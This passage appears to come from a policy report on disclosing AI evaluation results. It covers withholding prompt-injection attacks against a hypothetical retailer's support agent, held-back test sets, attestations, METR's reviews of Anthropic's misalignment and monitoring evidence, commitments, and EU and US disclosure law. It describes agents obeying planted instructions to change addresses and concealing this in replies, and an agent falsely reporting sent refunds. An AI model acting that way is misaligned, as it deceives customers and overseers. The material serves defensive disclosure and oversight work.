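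| Transcript | Developer's engineers | The method, and perhaps the wording | Whether the grader counted successes correctly | Give to the developer; publish a summary |
| Prompt | Developer's engineers | A ready-made attack | Whether the same attack works elsewhere | Give to the developer; review after the fix |

The hardest detail to decide whether to withhold is the name of the affected tool. If hundreds of companies use it, a private notice to all of them will probably leak. But without the notice, the retailer would leave the tool running for weeks when it could have protected itself in an afternoon. The notice should therefore include a precaution that works even if attackers read the notice. David C recommends limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. The retailer could make its software refuse address changes, or require a person to approve them, while the agent is handling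 a message from outside the company.

Redacting only the attack from a transcript may not hide it, because the agent may repeat or paraphrase the planted instruction in its next message, and its later actions may show what the instruction was. A written summary is safer and can still state at which step the agent obeyed, which check failed, and whether the customer would have noticed. The last point matters to buyers. In most scenarios of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final reply also concealed what had happened.

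Dziemian and colleagues similarly published success rates for each model, the number of attempts, and the software for running the test, but withheld most of the attack text. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything. Other researchers can ask the team to run the full set of 2,679 selected attacks on a model.

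The team did publish 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, choosing only attacks that failed against every closed model in the competition. This gave outsiders real examples to study without endangering users of the closed models. People who run Qwen got less protection, and nobody can update their copies for them. But anyone can download Qwen and look for attacks in private, so publishing the attacks helps an attacker less than it would for a closed model. The choice is defensible, though a company that uses Qwen for customer service might reasonably disagree.

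### What to publish instead

A report that withholds its test items can still tell readers a good deal about them. ISED suggests three substitutes.

The first is metadata, meaning facts about the items that don't reveal their content. For the delivery-message test, these could include the number of scenarios, the languages, the length of the messages and the date of writing. ISED also calls for an account of how the evaluators made and validated the data. The evaluators might explain that security specialists wrote the scenarios from real delivery messages, and that two people confirmed each one had a clear criterion for success. The last is synthetic examples, which are invented items that resemble the real ones but contain nothing dangerous. The retailer could see what a delivery message in the test looks like, with a harmless instruction in place of the attack.

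A synthetic example shows the format of a test but can't prove that the real items are equally difficult or well written. McCaslin and colleagues accept a real item with the dangerous parts removed, which is better evidence. In their model answer for a biology test, the reader sees the structure of the question and the approximate length of each redacted passage. The report also places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty, which is close to typical.

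ISED recommends publishing part of the test set and holding back the rest when items are safe but might leak into training data. Readers can inspect the public items, and testers can check for contamination by comparing a model's results on the two parts. If the model does much better on the public items, it may have seen them in training.

Suppose the retailer's industry association writes 500 support conversations, publishes 400 and holds back 100. A new model resolves 92% of the public conversations and 78% of the held-back ones. The gap is 14 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 23, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 78% is a better estimate of how the model will do on new conversations of the same kind. If the association had held back only 20 conversations and the model had resolved 16, the gap would have been 12 points, but it could plausibly have been due to chance.

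This comparison works only if the association chooses the held-back items at random, because otherwise they may be harder than the rest. The association should also choose them before testing any model. Reuel and colleagues list both held-back items and contamination among the matters to settle before a test begins.

Nobody has settled how many test items to withhold. ISED notes that developers can use published items to generate similar ones for training, and concludes that only withholding a large proportion will substantially reduce contamination. But the more items the association withholds, the less outsiders can examine, and a badly written question is more likely to stay in the test if only its author has seen it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish enough items for critics to judge their quality and base the headline score on the rest.

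Even held-back items become less useful with use. To test a model that runs on the developer's computers, the association has to send its questions there and trust the developer not to keep them for training. It could get a written commitment and replace some items every few months. ISED thinks impartial third parties, including government institutes, are well placed to keep these items and run the tests.

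Some testers put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their published files. Developers can search for the string to remove the files from their training data, and outsiders can check whether a model has learned it. The string is easy to add and worth including, but it offers limited protection. Someone may copy the questions to another website without the string, and ISED doubts that developers can reliably keep any public information out of training data.

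Attack tests also go out of date because attackers and defences both improve. Dziemian and colleagues therefore planned to repeat their competition with new scenarios and current models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. Regular replacement also lets testers be more open, because they can release old items once those items no longer affect a score and the attacks in them no longer work.

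### Publishing after a fix

Many details need protection for only a short time, and a fixed timetable keeps a temporary delay from becoming permanent. The best-known timetable is Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero waits 30 days after the patch's release for users to install it, so a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes the details anyway, though it may give a vendor that is nearly finished another 14 days. When criminals are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90.

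In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing flaws without their details. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team will name the vendor and the product and give the dates of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). It will withhold technical details and exploit code. Willis, quoted in CyberScoop, says the notice alerts people without showing attackers how to exploit the flaw.

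AI is making this timetable harder to rely on. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security researcher Himanshu Anand's view that the assumptions behind the 90-day model no longer hold, including the assumption that the person who found a flaw is probably the only one who knows about it. If attackers can work out the flaw from a patch within minutes, the 30 days for installation protect users mainly from attackers who haven't examined the patch. A developer that hosts its own model can change it for everyone using the current version without showing attackers the change. Customers who have chosen to stay on an older version remain exposed, as do people running downloaded copies.

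The retailer's developer could adopt most of the Project Zero timetable, but it would need a different definition of a fix. Since prompt injection may never be fully preventable, the developer should run the withheld attacks and new variations on the updated agent, and publish the success rates for both. It should also test whether the attacks work on other companies' models. If they do, it should notify those companies and keep the attack prompts private, even after it has fixed its own agent.

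If 90 days pass without a fix, the developer should name the affected tool and recommend precautions, but still withhold the prompt. This is more cautious than Project Zero's rule because publishing a software flaw puts pressure on a vendor that could write a patch, whereas publishing an AI attack with no reliable remedy may mainly help attackers. Customers can still put pressure on the developer once they know which tool is unsafe and how long it has been unsafe.

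A first public notice could read: "On 4 November 2026 an outside tester reported that messages from third parties can make our support agent take an unauthorised action. We have told affected customers how to limit the risk. We will name the affected tool and publish new test results by 2 February 2027, whether or not we have a fix."

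## Vouching for evidence that readers cannot see

Until February, customers who read that notice have only the developer's word for what the tester found. They can't check whether the attack worked in only five scenarios or affects only one tool. The developer can give them better grounds for trust without releasing the attack, most directly by letting someone else examine the evidence.

### What an attestation should contain

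In STREAM, an attestation is a statement by an independent party, such as a government AI institute, that has seen the details left out of the public report. McCaslin and colleagues flag the fields where developers are most likely to need an attestation, but allow one for any detail whose release would reasonably seem to harm the public.

A bare endorsement might read: "An independent expert has reviewed the withheld material and agrees that the risk is low." The retailer can't tell whether the expert read the transcripts or a summary, who chose the material, or whether the developer edited the sentence. The expert may also have agreed with the conclusion but rejected the reasons for it.

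For the test of unauthorised address changes, a useful attestation could read as follows, with invented details:

"The developer gave us all 2,000 transcripts and the full and public versions of its report. Over six days we read the 30 attempts it counted as successes and 100 others we picked at random. We agree that all 30 succeeded. Two of the 100 were also successes, which the grader missed because it read only the agent's final message. We did not test the agent ourselves. The developer paid us a fixed fee in advance. It was allowed to remove attack details from this statement but removed nothing."

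Two missed successes in 100 suggest about 39 among the 1,970 attempts that the developer counted as failures. Without seeing any of the attacks, the retailer can therefore estimate that the true total is about 70 rather than 30, and the success rate about 3.5% rather than 1.5%. The sample is small, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 170.

The outside party needs both the full and public versions to judge whether the public one misleads. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts of both. The outside party also needs original records, since a summary can contain the developer's mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed part of a later Anthropic report, it found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

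STREAM also asks how much time the developer had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed about what they meant. An outside party is well placed to report such disagreement, because a developer has little reason to publicize disputes among its own staff.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports on how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition was 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and raised the company's risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means a model acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. METR read the internal version of the report, which was redacted for the public.

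In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

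Readers need to know why METR agreed with Anthropic, because the reasons affect how long the agreement holds. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relies on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Their agreement therefore stops applying once a more capable model arrives, whereas one based on good monitoring might have lasted longer. Readers who remember only that METR agreed the risk was low could easily apply that judgment to the next model.

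The withheld examples are a harder problem for anyone relying on a redacted report, because redaction can bias the evidence that remains. A case in which monitoring failed is more useful to an attacker than one in which it worked, so a developer that redacts purely for security will tend to remove failures first. The public evidence then looks too favourable, even if nobody meant to deceive. METR's finding doesn't show why Anthropic withheld these examples, but readers of the public version would have overrated the monitoring whatever the reason.

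A developer can correct much of this bias with one sentence, such as "The withheld examples include cases in which our monitoring failed, and they lowered our reviewer's opinion of it." An attestation should always make clear whether the withheld evidence raised or lowered the reviewer's opinion of the safeguard. If a report redacts its evidence about a safeguard and nobody discloses which, the retailer should assume the safeguard is somewhat worse than it looks.

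METR's review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues state at the top that it was relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. A reviewer who sees only a company's own report can find weak arguments and misleading omissions, but not a fault that the company itself has missed. In the August report, for example, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months, and it raised its earlier assessment of one chemical and biological risk as a result. Someone reviewing Anthropic's paperwork during those months would probably not have learned of the gap.

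Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. In response to Anthropic's comments on the draft, METR made minor wording changes, clarified some points and improved its method, but did not change its conclusions.

METR had previously accepted Anthropic's conclusion without accepting its case, in a review of the February 2026 report. That review concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development (R&D) in any field. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. The staff survey had a small sample, coarse questions and problematic framing. METR was persuaded by evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic planned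 to revise the public report, so METR published a second review to cover the expected changes. It still advised readers to start with the first review, which assessed the version METR originally received.

### When most of the evidence is missing

In November METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely give their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds are missing. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without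 revealing the confidential information.

How much readers learn can depend on small differences in wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

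The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, so a check for false statements would have passed it, but a reader could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3. This matters because developers promise to take further precautions at set thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An attester should therefore check each sentence and also compare the impression the public text gives with the full evidence.

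Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that private reviewers can yet vouch for unpublished evidence. An auditor needs a settled claim and an agreed method for checking it. Companies don't make standardised claims about losing control of AI, and there is no agreed way to measure the risk, so an outside verification is one group's judgement. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't dispute that judgement or develop better standards from it.

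METR's own experience supports this argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts' views would help most in such cases. But publishing methods that speed up AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying. Attestation works best for facts that two careful people would record the same way, such as how many attacks succeeded or which version the testers ran. For a judgement about catastrophic risk, an attestation is better than nothing but a poor substitute for the evidence.

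### How independent the reviewer is

METR worked on very different terms in October and November.

| | Misalignment review, October | AI research assessment, November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other non-public data |
| What Anthropic could remove | Any part, or the whole review | Non-public information |
| What Anthropic did remove | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
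| What METR disclosed about redactions | There were none | Whether important findings depended on them, and a description of each important one |

The November terms were better on paper, but only the October review was published in full. A reviewer with deeper access sees more confidential information, so the developer has more to redact. Readers need to know both what the reviewer saw and what the developer removed.

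The right to disclose redactions is the most valuable one in the table. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. If a developer could forbid such a statement as well as redact the report, readers could not tell a complete report from a heavily cut one. A veto is worse, because the public may never learn that an unfavourable review existed. A developer that keeps a veto should at least announce each review when it begins, so that people notice if no result appears.

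Payment is harder to judge from outside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a sensible minimum standard: evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and with Accenture, a large consulting firm. A buyer would want to know what other business a consulting firm does with the developer, since a modest evaluation fee may matter less than a large contract elsewhere. A fixed fee paid before the work starts removes one incentive to favor the developer, but the evaluator can still hope to be hired again. Staufer and colleagues want reports to say how reviewers were paid and selected, and almost none do. To protect reviewers' privacy, they would let a report describe the reviewers' backgrounds anonymously and as a group.

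Whether a review finds anything the developer doesn't already know often depends on how much time and access the reviewers have. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team would get employee-like access. Akinai Kanehiro (春夏冬, 2026) reports in a Japanese news article that the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic reportedly has no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis. Unlike the October reviewers, such a team can check a suspicious figure against the underlying records. But its daily work depends on the company's continued cooperation, which is in tension with Anthropic's own rule about operational dependence. A fixed term that the developer can't cut short would help.

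Reviewers also learn a great deal from talking to staff, but staff may fear for their jobs or be unsure what they can safely say. Before a review starts, the developer should put in writing which staff may speak to the reviewers, what they may share and through which channels, and promise not to punish anyone who keeps to those terms. The reviewers can then report whether they could interview staff without a manager present.

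### Staged access

People other than a single reviewer might also need withheld material. ISED suggests three levels of detail. The public gets enough to understand the result without being able to misuse it. Trusted institutions, such as governments and oversight bodies, get more under suitable controls. Developers get detailed findings, including the vulnerabilities, because they have to fix them.

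For the address-change attack, the public would get the success rate and the number of attempts, a government institute would get the transcripts, and the developer would get everything. ISED would limit hazardous material to vetted recipients with a legitimate need for it. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so the developer or tester should keep a list of who received which file and when.

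If the institute reads the transcripts but publishes nothing, this arrangement does little for the retailer, who knows only that somebody in government has them. The institute should publish an attestation, or at least confirm what it received and whether it examined the material.

ISED's scheme also has no obvious place for the retailer, which is more exposed to the attack than the general public but is not an oversight body. A fourth level would suit affected customers, who would get the private notice about the tool and the results for their own configuration. A hospital or bank with its own security team might reasonably ask for more under a confidentiality agreement.

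Giving trusted institutions access also creates a commercial problem, because an evaluator that works with four competing developers holds secrets from all of them. This is one reason developers want redaction rights. A right to remove a training method or a hardware figure is easy to defend, but a right to remove anything non-public would also let developers remove damaging test results, which are non-public until someone publishes them.

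### Committing to a document before releasing it

An attestation requires readers to trust the attester, while a cryptographic commitment requires almost no trust but proves much less. The developer publishes a short code now and the document later, and anyone can check whether the two match.

Suppose the retailer's developer wants to show in February that it identified the affected tool in November and did not change its story afterwards.

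1. It writes a sentence: "The affected tool is the one that changes delivery addresses."
2. It generates a long random number, called a salt, and adds it to the sentence.
3. It runs the result through SHA-256, a public hash function that turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing even a comma produces a completely different string.
4. It prints the string in the notice of 4 November and emails the notice to customers, so that it can't quietly replace the string later.
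5. On 2 February it publishes the sentence and the salt. Anyone can run SHA-256 on them and compare the result with the November string.

The salt keeps the tool secret in the meantime. Without it, if the agent had only ten tools, an attacker who guessed the sentence's wording could hash all ten versions and see which matched. With a random 256-bit salt, the attacker would also have to guess one of 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers, too many for any computer to try.

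The developer can't change the sentence either. To do so, it would need two different texts with the same hash, and finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any existing computer could make. So a match in February proves that the developer had committed to this exact text by November.

The match doesn't prove that the text is true, because a false or incomplete statement also produces a valid hash. If the attack also affected the refund tool and the developer left that out, the February check would still succeed. The developer could also publish ten hashes in different places, one for each tool, and later reveal only the text that suits it. To prevent this, the notice should number every commitment and give its purpose and release date. A customer can then see if a text is never released, though nobody can recover it from its hash.

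Items that may be released at different times each need their own hash and salt. If the developer hashed the tool's name and the attack prompt together, customers could not check the name without also seeing the prompt. Even if the prompt is never safe to release, a government institute can use its hash to confirm that the prompt it examined is the one the developer committed to in November.

Commitments become more powerful when an outside reviewer picks what to check. The developer could hash each transcript from its original test of 500 support conversations together with its grade, and publish all 500 hashes. The reviewer would then choose 60 conversations at random and ask to see them, when the developer could no longer improve or replace those transcripts. If 25 of the 500 grades were wrong, the sample would include at least one about 96% of the time. The reviewer would still have to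 notice the error, and would learn nothing about conversations the developer had dropped before publishing the hashes.

Commitments also suit the forecasts and pass marks that a developer registers before a test.

### Flaws that outsiders report

All these arrangements start with evidence the developer already has, or with reviewers it has agreed to admit. Outsiders who find a flaw on their own can provide evidence that the developer did not select. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed three changes to make flaws easier to report. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to every organisation that the flaw might affect.

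The safe harbour matters because testing a model's defences often breaks the terms of service, and a researcher who fears a lawsuit may stay silent or post the attack anonymously. FLARE-AI already has the form and the routing.

Suppose someone on the retailer's staff notices that the agent tells Portuguese-speaking customers it has sent refunds when it hasn't. A useful report would give the product version, the date, the steps to reproduce the problem, how often it happened and who else might be affected. The developer would acknowledge the report, try to reproduce the problem and set a date for a fix. A coordinator would keep a copy of the report and notify other companies that use the same model.

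The coordinator's copy also lets buyers check what the developer says about its record. The developer might state in its next evaluation report that outsiders reported 48 suspected flaws in three months, of which it confirmed 19 and fixed 12. If the coordinator forwarded 61 reports in that period, it can publish that number without describing any of the flaws, and the retailer can ask what happened to the other 13.

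## What the law requires developers to publish

The retailer can ask about the other 13 reports, but the developer has to answer only if a law or contract requires it. The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York don't entitle the retailer to the figure it wants most, the failure rate with its own customers. Some of the duties in these laws concern ordinary reliability, such as how often a hiring tool misjudges applicants, while others concern catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. The rules that require the most detailed test results today are about catastrophic harm, and the EU's duty to give users accuracy figures doesn't start until December 2027.

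### Accuracy figures for high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these include stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products also counts. The company that puts a high-risk system on the market (the provider) must give instructions for use to every organisation that uses it (the deployers).

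The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the instructions to give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change them. The provider must also report performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate". The Commission's text of *Article 15* adds that the instructions must name the accuracy metrics.

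Suppose a provider tests a hiring tool on 1,000 applications in English, and the tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 92% of them. The instructions would have to state the 92% figure and explain what it measures. If the provider could foresee lower accuracy on applications in Portuguese, it would have to warn users, but it is less clear that it would have to measure that accuracy. Neither article requires the provider to report the number of tests or a confidence interval, so users might not be able to tell whether the 92% came from 1,000 applications or 50.

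The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

None of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, set the start at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance. A system already on the market at the start date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A company that buys a hiring tool in 2026 may therefore never receive these instructions.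 Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

A support agent that handles orders and refunds is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the retailer probably won't receive such instructions for it even after 2027.

The 2026 amendments also cover companies that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider will have to inform them about "known limitations and failure modes" and, where relevant, give them access for testing. This is the Act's most direct duty to disclose weaknesses, but it covers only the ways a system fails, not how often it does. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, so cautious developers have good reason to include that in their terms.

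### What companies that build on a model receive

The EU's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The Act requires developers to give different information to regulators and to customers. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, a developer must record its evaluation results and, on request, give them to national authorities or the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. Companies that build AI systems on the model get documentation that should give them "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations. The developer doesn't have to include trade secrets.

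The European Commission's text of *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of that documentation, including the model's intended tasks, release date, size, licence, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its data. Test scores and failure rates are not on the list. A developer could therefore supply every listed item, including the fact that the model accepts photographs, without telling the retailer how often it misreads them. The retailer could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without such figures, but the Act doesn't specify how much detail a good understanding requires.

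The retailer is directly entitled to this documentation only if it builds its own agent on the model. If it buys a finished agent, the agent's vendor receives the documentation and decides what to pass on. Developers of open-source models are exempt if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

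Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Signing is optional, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form that marks who should see each item. For instance, the AI Office can see the exact number of parameters, while national authorities and companies building on the model get a range. Details of the training process and its energy use go only to the authorities. None of the items marked for companies covers how well the model performs.

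A separate commitment is more useful to the retailer. Signatories promise to answer a company's requests for further information it needs to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations, or to meet its own duties under the Act. They must reply within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. The retailer could ask how often the model fails in Portuguese refund conversations that include photographs. The developer could still withhold confidential business information, and the code doesn't commit it to running a new test. But even learning that the developer had never tested such conversations would help the retailer decide whether to buy.

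### Reports about catastrophic harm

Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must also write a Model Report. The code's safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires this report to contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks. The report must describe the tasks, the scoring, how testers drew out the model's full abilities, and any comparison with people. These make up many of the items in the technical checklists.

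The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a grader had wrongly marked 10% of the answers, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including at least one of those grading errors. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 50 the chance would exceed 99%.

The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. It should arrive by the time the model goes on the market, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one. For the public, the code's safety chapter calls for only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, and the code doesn't require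 it to mark what it removed.

The update rules are stricter than most developers' current practice with system cards. A developer must revise the report if new developments seriously undermine the external validity of its tests. Evidence that a model had behaved well only because it recognised a test would probably qualify. If a change to the model requires an update, the developer must finish the new report before releasing the change. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

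California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025).

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the release date, supported languages, output formats, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements with a system card that contains all this information.

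SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks largely unsupervised, or evading control. A support agent that misdirects 110 refunds a week falls far below this threshold. The retailer would learn from the report whether the model supports Portuguese, but not how well. It might not even learn whether the model can read photographs, because the law requires developers to list output formats but not input formats.

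SB 53 handles omissions better than the EU code's public summary. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, but they have to trust the stated reason.

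The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. This ban doesn't cover an inflated score on customer service tasks, though laws against misleading advertising may.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as closely following California's, with a few important differences. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the law now identifies large developers by revenue instead of computing power. The state's financial services department can write detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for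 Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so developers may have to report more than the statute lists.

The federal government has opposed state laws of this kind. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge those that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and New York went ahead with its amendments to the RAISE Act after the order. In the summer of 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the act's starting date. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

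### Federal agreements, purchasing and health software

At the federal level, the US has mostly asked developers to share information voluntarily. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages them to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In September, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to release the unpublished framework for the government's reviews of these models. Without the framework, buyers can't tell what a review covered.

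The White House Accord of September 2026, also voluntary, set a December 2026 deadline for developers to bring in outside auditors. An audit's value to a buyer depends on how independent the auditor is and whether the auditor can publish its findings.

Purchasing rules can apply to ordinary products that the catastrophic-risk laws don't cover. Under US federal rules, agencies request model or system cards from AI vendors, so they have a document to examine before they buy. The card may not include useful figures, though, because it can satisfy the request without covering the agency's own work.

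The US health department's rule for certified health-record software, known as HTI-1, comes closest to what the retailer wants. It lists facts that users should be able to see about a predictive tool, including its performance on outside data and, where available, on local data. Michigan's hospital staff did not have that local figure when they started using the sepsis tool. But the software can list local results as unavailable, and the department has proposed removing the requirement for these descriptions, so a hospital should check whether the rule still applies before relying on it.

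### Would the retailer learn its own failure rate?

The table compares the main legal duties and the EU code. New York's law is similar enough to California's that the last row roughly describes both, except for the starting date.

| Regime | In force in December 2026? | Who receives evaluation information | When the developer must update it | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU instructions for high-risk systems | No | Organisations that use the system | No fixed timetable, but the instructions must be correct | No specific exception in Article 13 |
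| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Authorities get results on request; companies building on the model get its capabilities and limitations | Must keep it up to date | Trade secrets, in the companies' version |
| EU code, documentation form | Yes, for signatories | Authorities and companies get different items | After relevant changes; old versions kept for ten years | Trade secrets, in the companies' version |
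| EU code, Model Report | Yes, for signatories with systemic-risk models | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | After important changes, and usually every six months for the most capable models | Sensitive commercial and security details, in the public summary |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The public | With each new or substantially modified model | Trade secrets and security details, with an explanation |

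None of these rules would give the retailer a failure rate for Portuguese conversations that involve photographs, its own refund tool and policies. The instructions the EU requires for high-risk systems would come closest if they applied, because they must cover expected accuracy and the circumstances that change it. Among the rules already in force, the retailer's best option is the code's 14-day request, if the developer has signed the code and the retailer builds its own agent.

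Signatories have to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years, but they promise to give companies only the latest one. The retailer should therefore save a copy of whatever documentation it relied on when it chose the model.

### Whether the law should demand more detail

The main argument for mandatory reporting appears in SB 53, where California's legislature found that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The gaps in evaluation records described earlier support that finding, and they are as serious for ordinary reliability as for catastrophic risk. A large bank may be able to refuse a contract until a developer supplies its test settings and failure counts, but a small retailer usually can't.

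The strongest objection is that lawmakers may demand figures before anyone has agreed how to measure them. The EU did this with high-risk systems, and it cited a heavier compliance burden than expected when explaining the delay. Hochul similarly complained that the original RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Different rules in every state would add to the cost of compliance.

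A mandatory figure could also mislead buyers. If every developer had to publish one success rate for customer service, each would have a reason to test on easy conversations, and buyers might trust the number more because the law required it.

These are good arguments against a single compulsory score, but much weaker ones against making developers publish facts they already have, such as their test settings, their failure counts and which "supported" languages they actually tested. Publishing those facts would take little effort, and developers could redact the few that help attackers or competitors and explain why, as in California.

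Developers cannot measure the failure rate for every customer in advance, so the law could require them to answer customers' questions and let customers test a system before they buy it. The EU's amended rules already take this approach when a company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one. Extending it to ordinary business systems would help the retailer more than a longer system card would, although a small developer might need to charge for the work.

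There is little evidence so far on whether companies comply. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models are only four months old, and neither New York's law nor the EU's high-risk rules have taken effect. California's first annual reports, due from January 2027, will cover safety incidents and whistleblowers' reports, not the quality of what developers publish.

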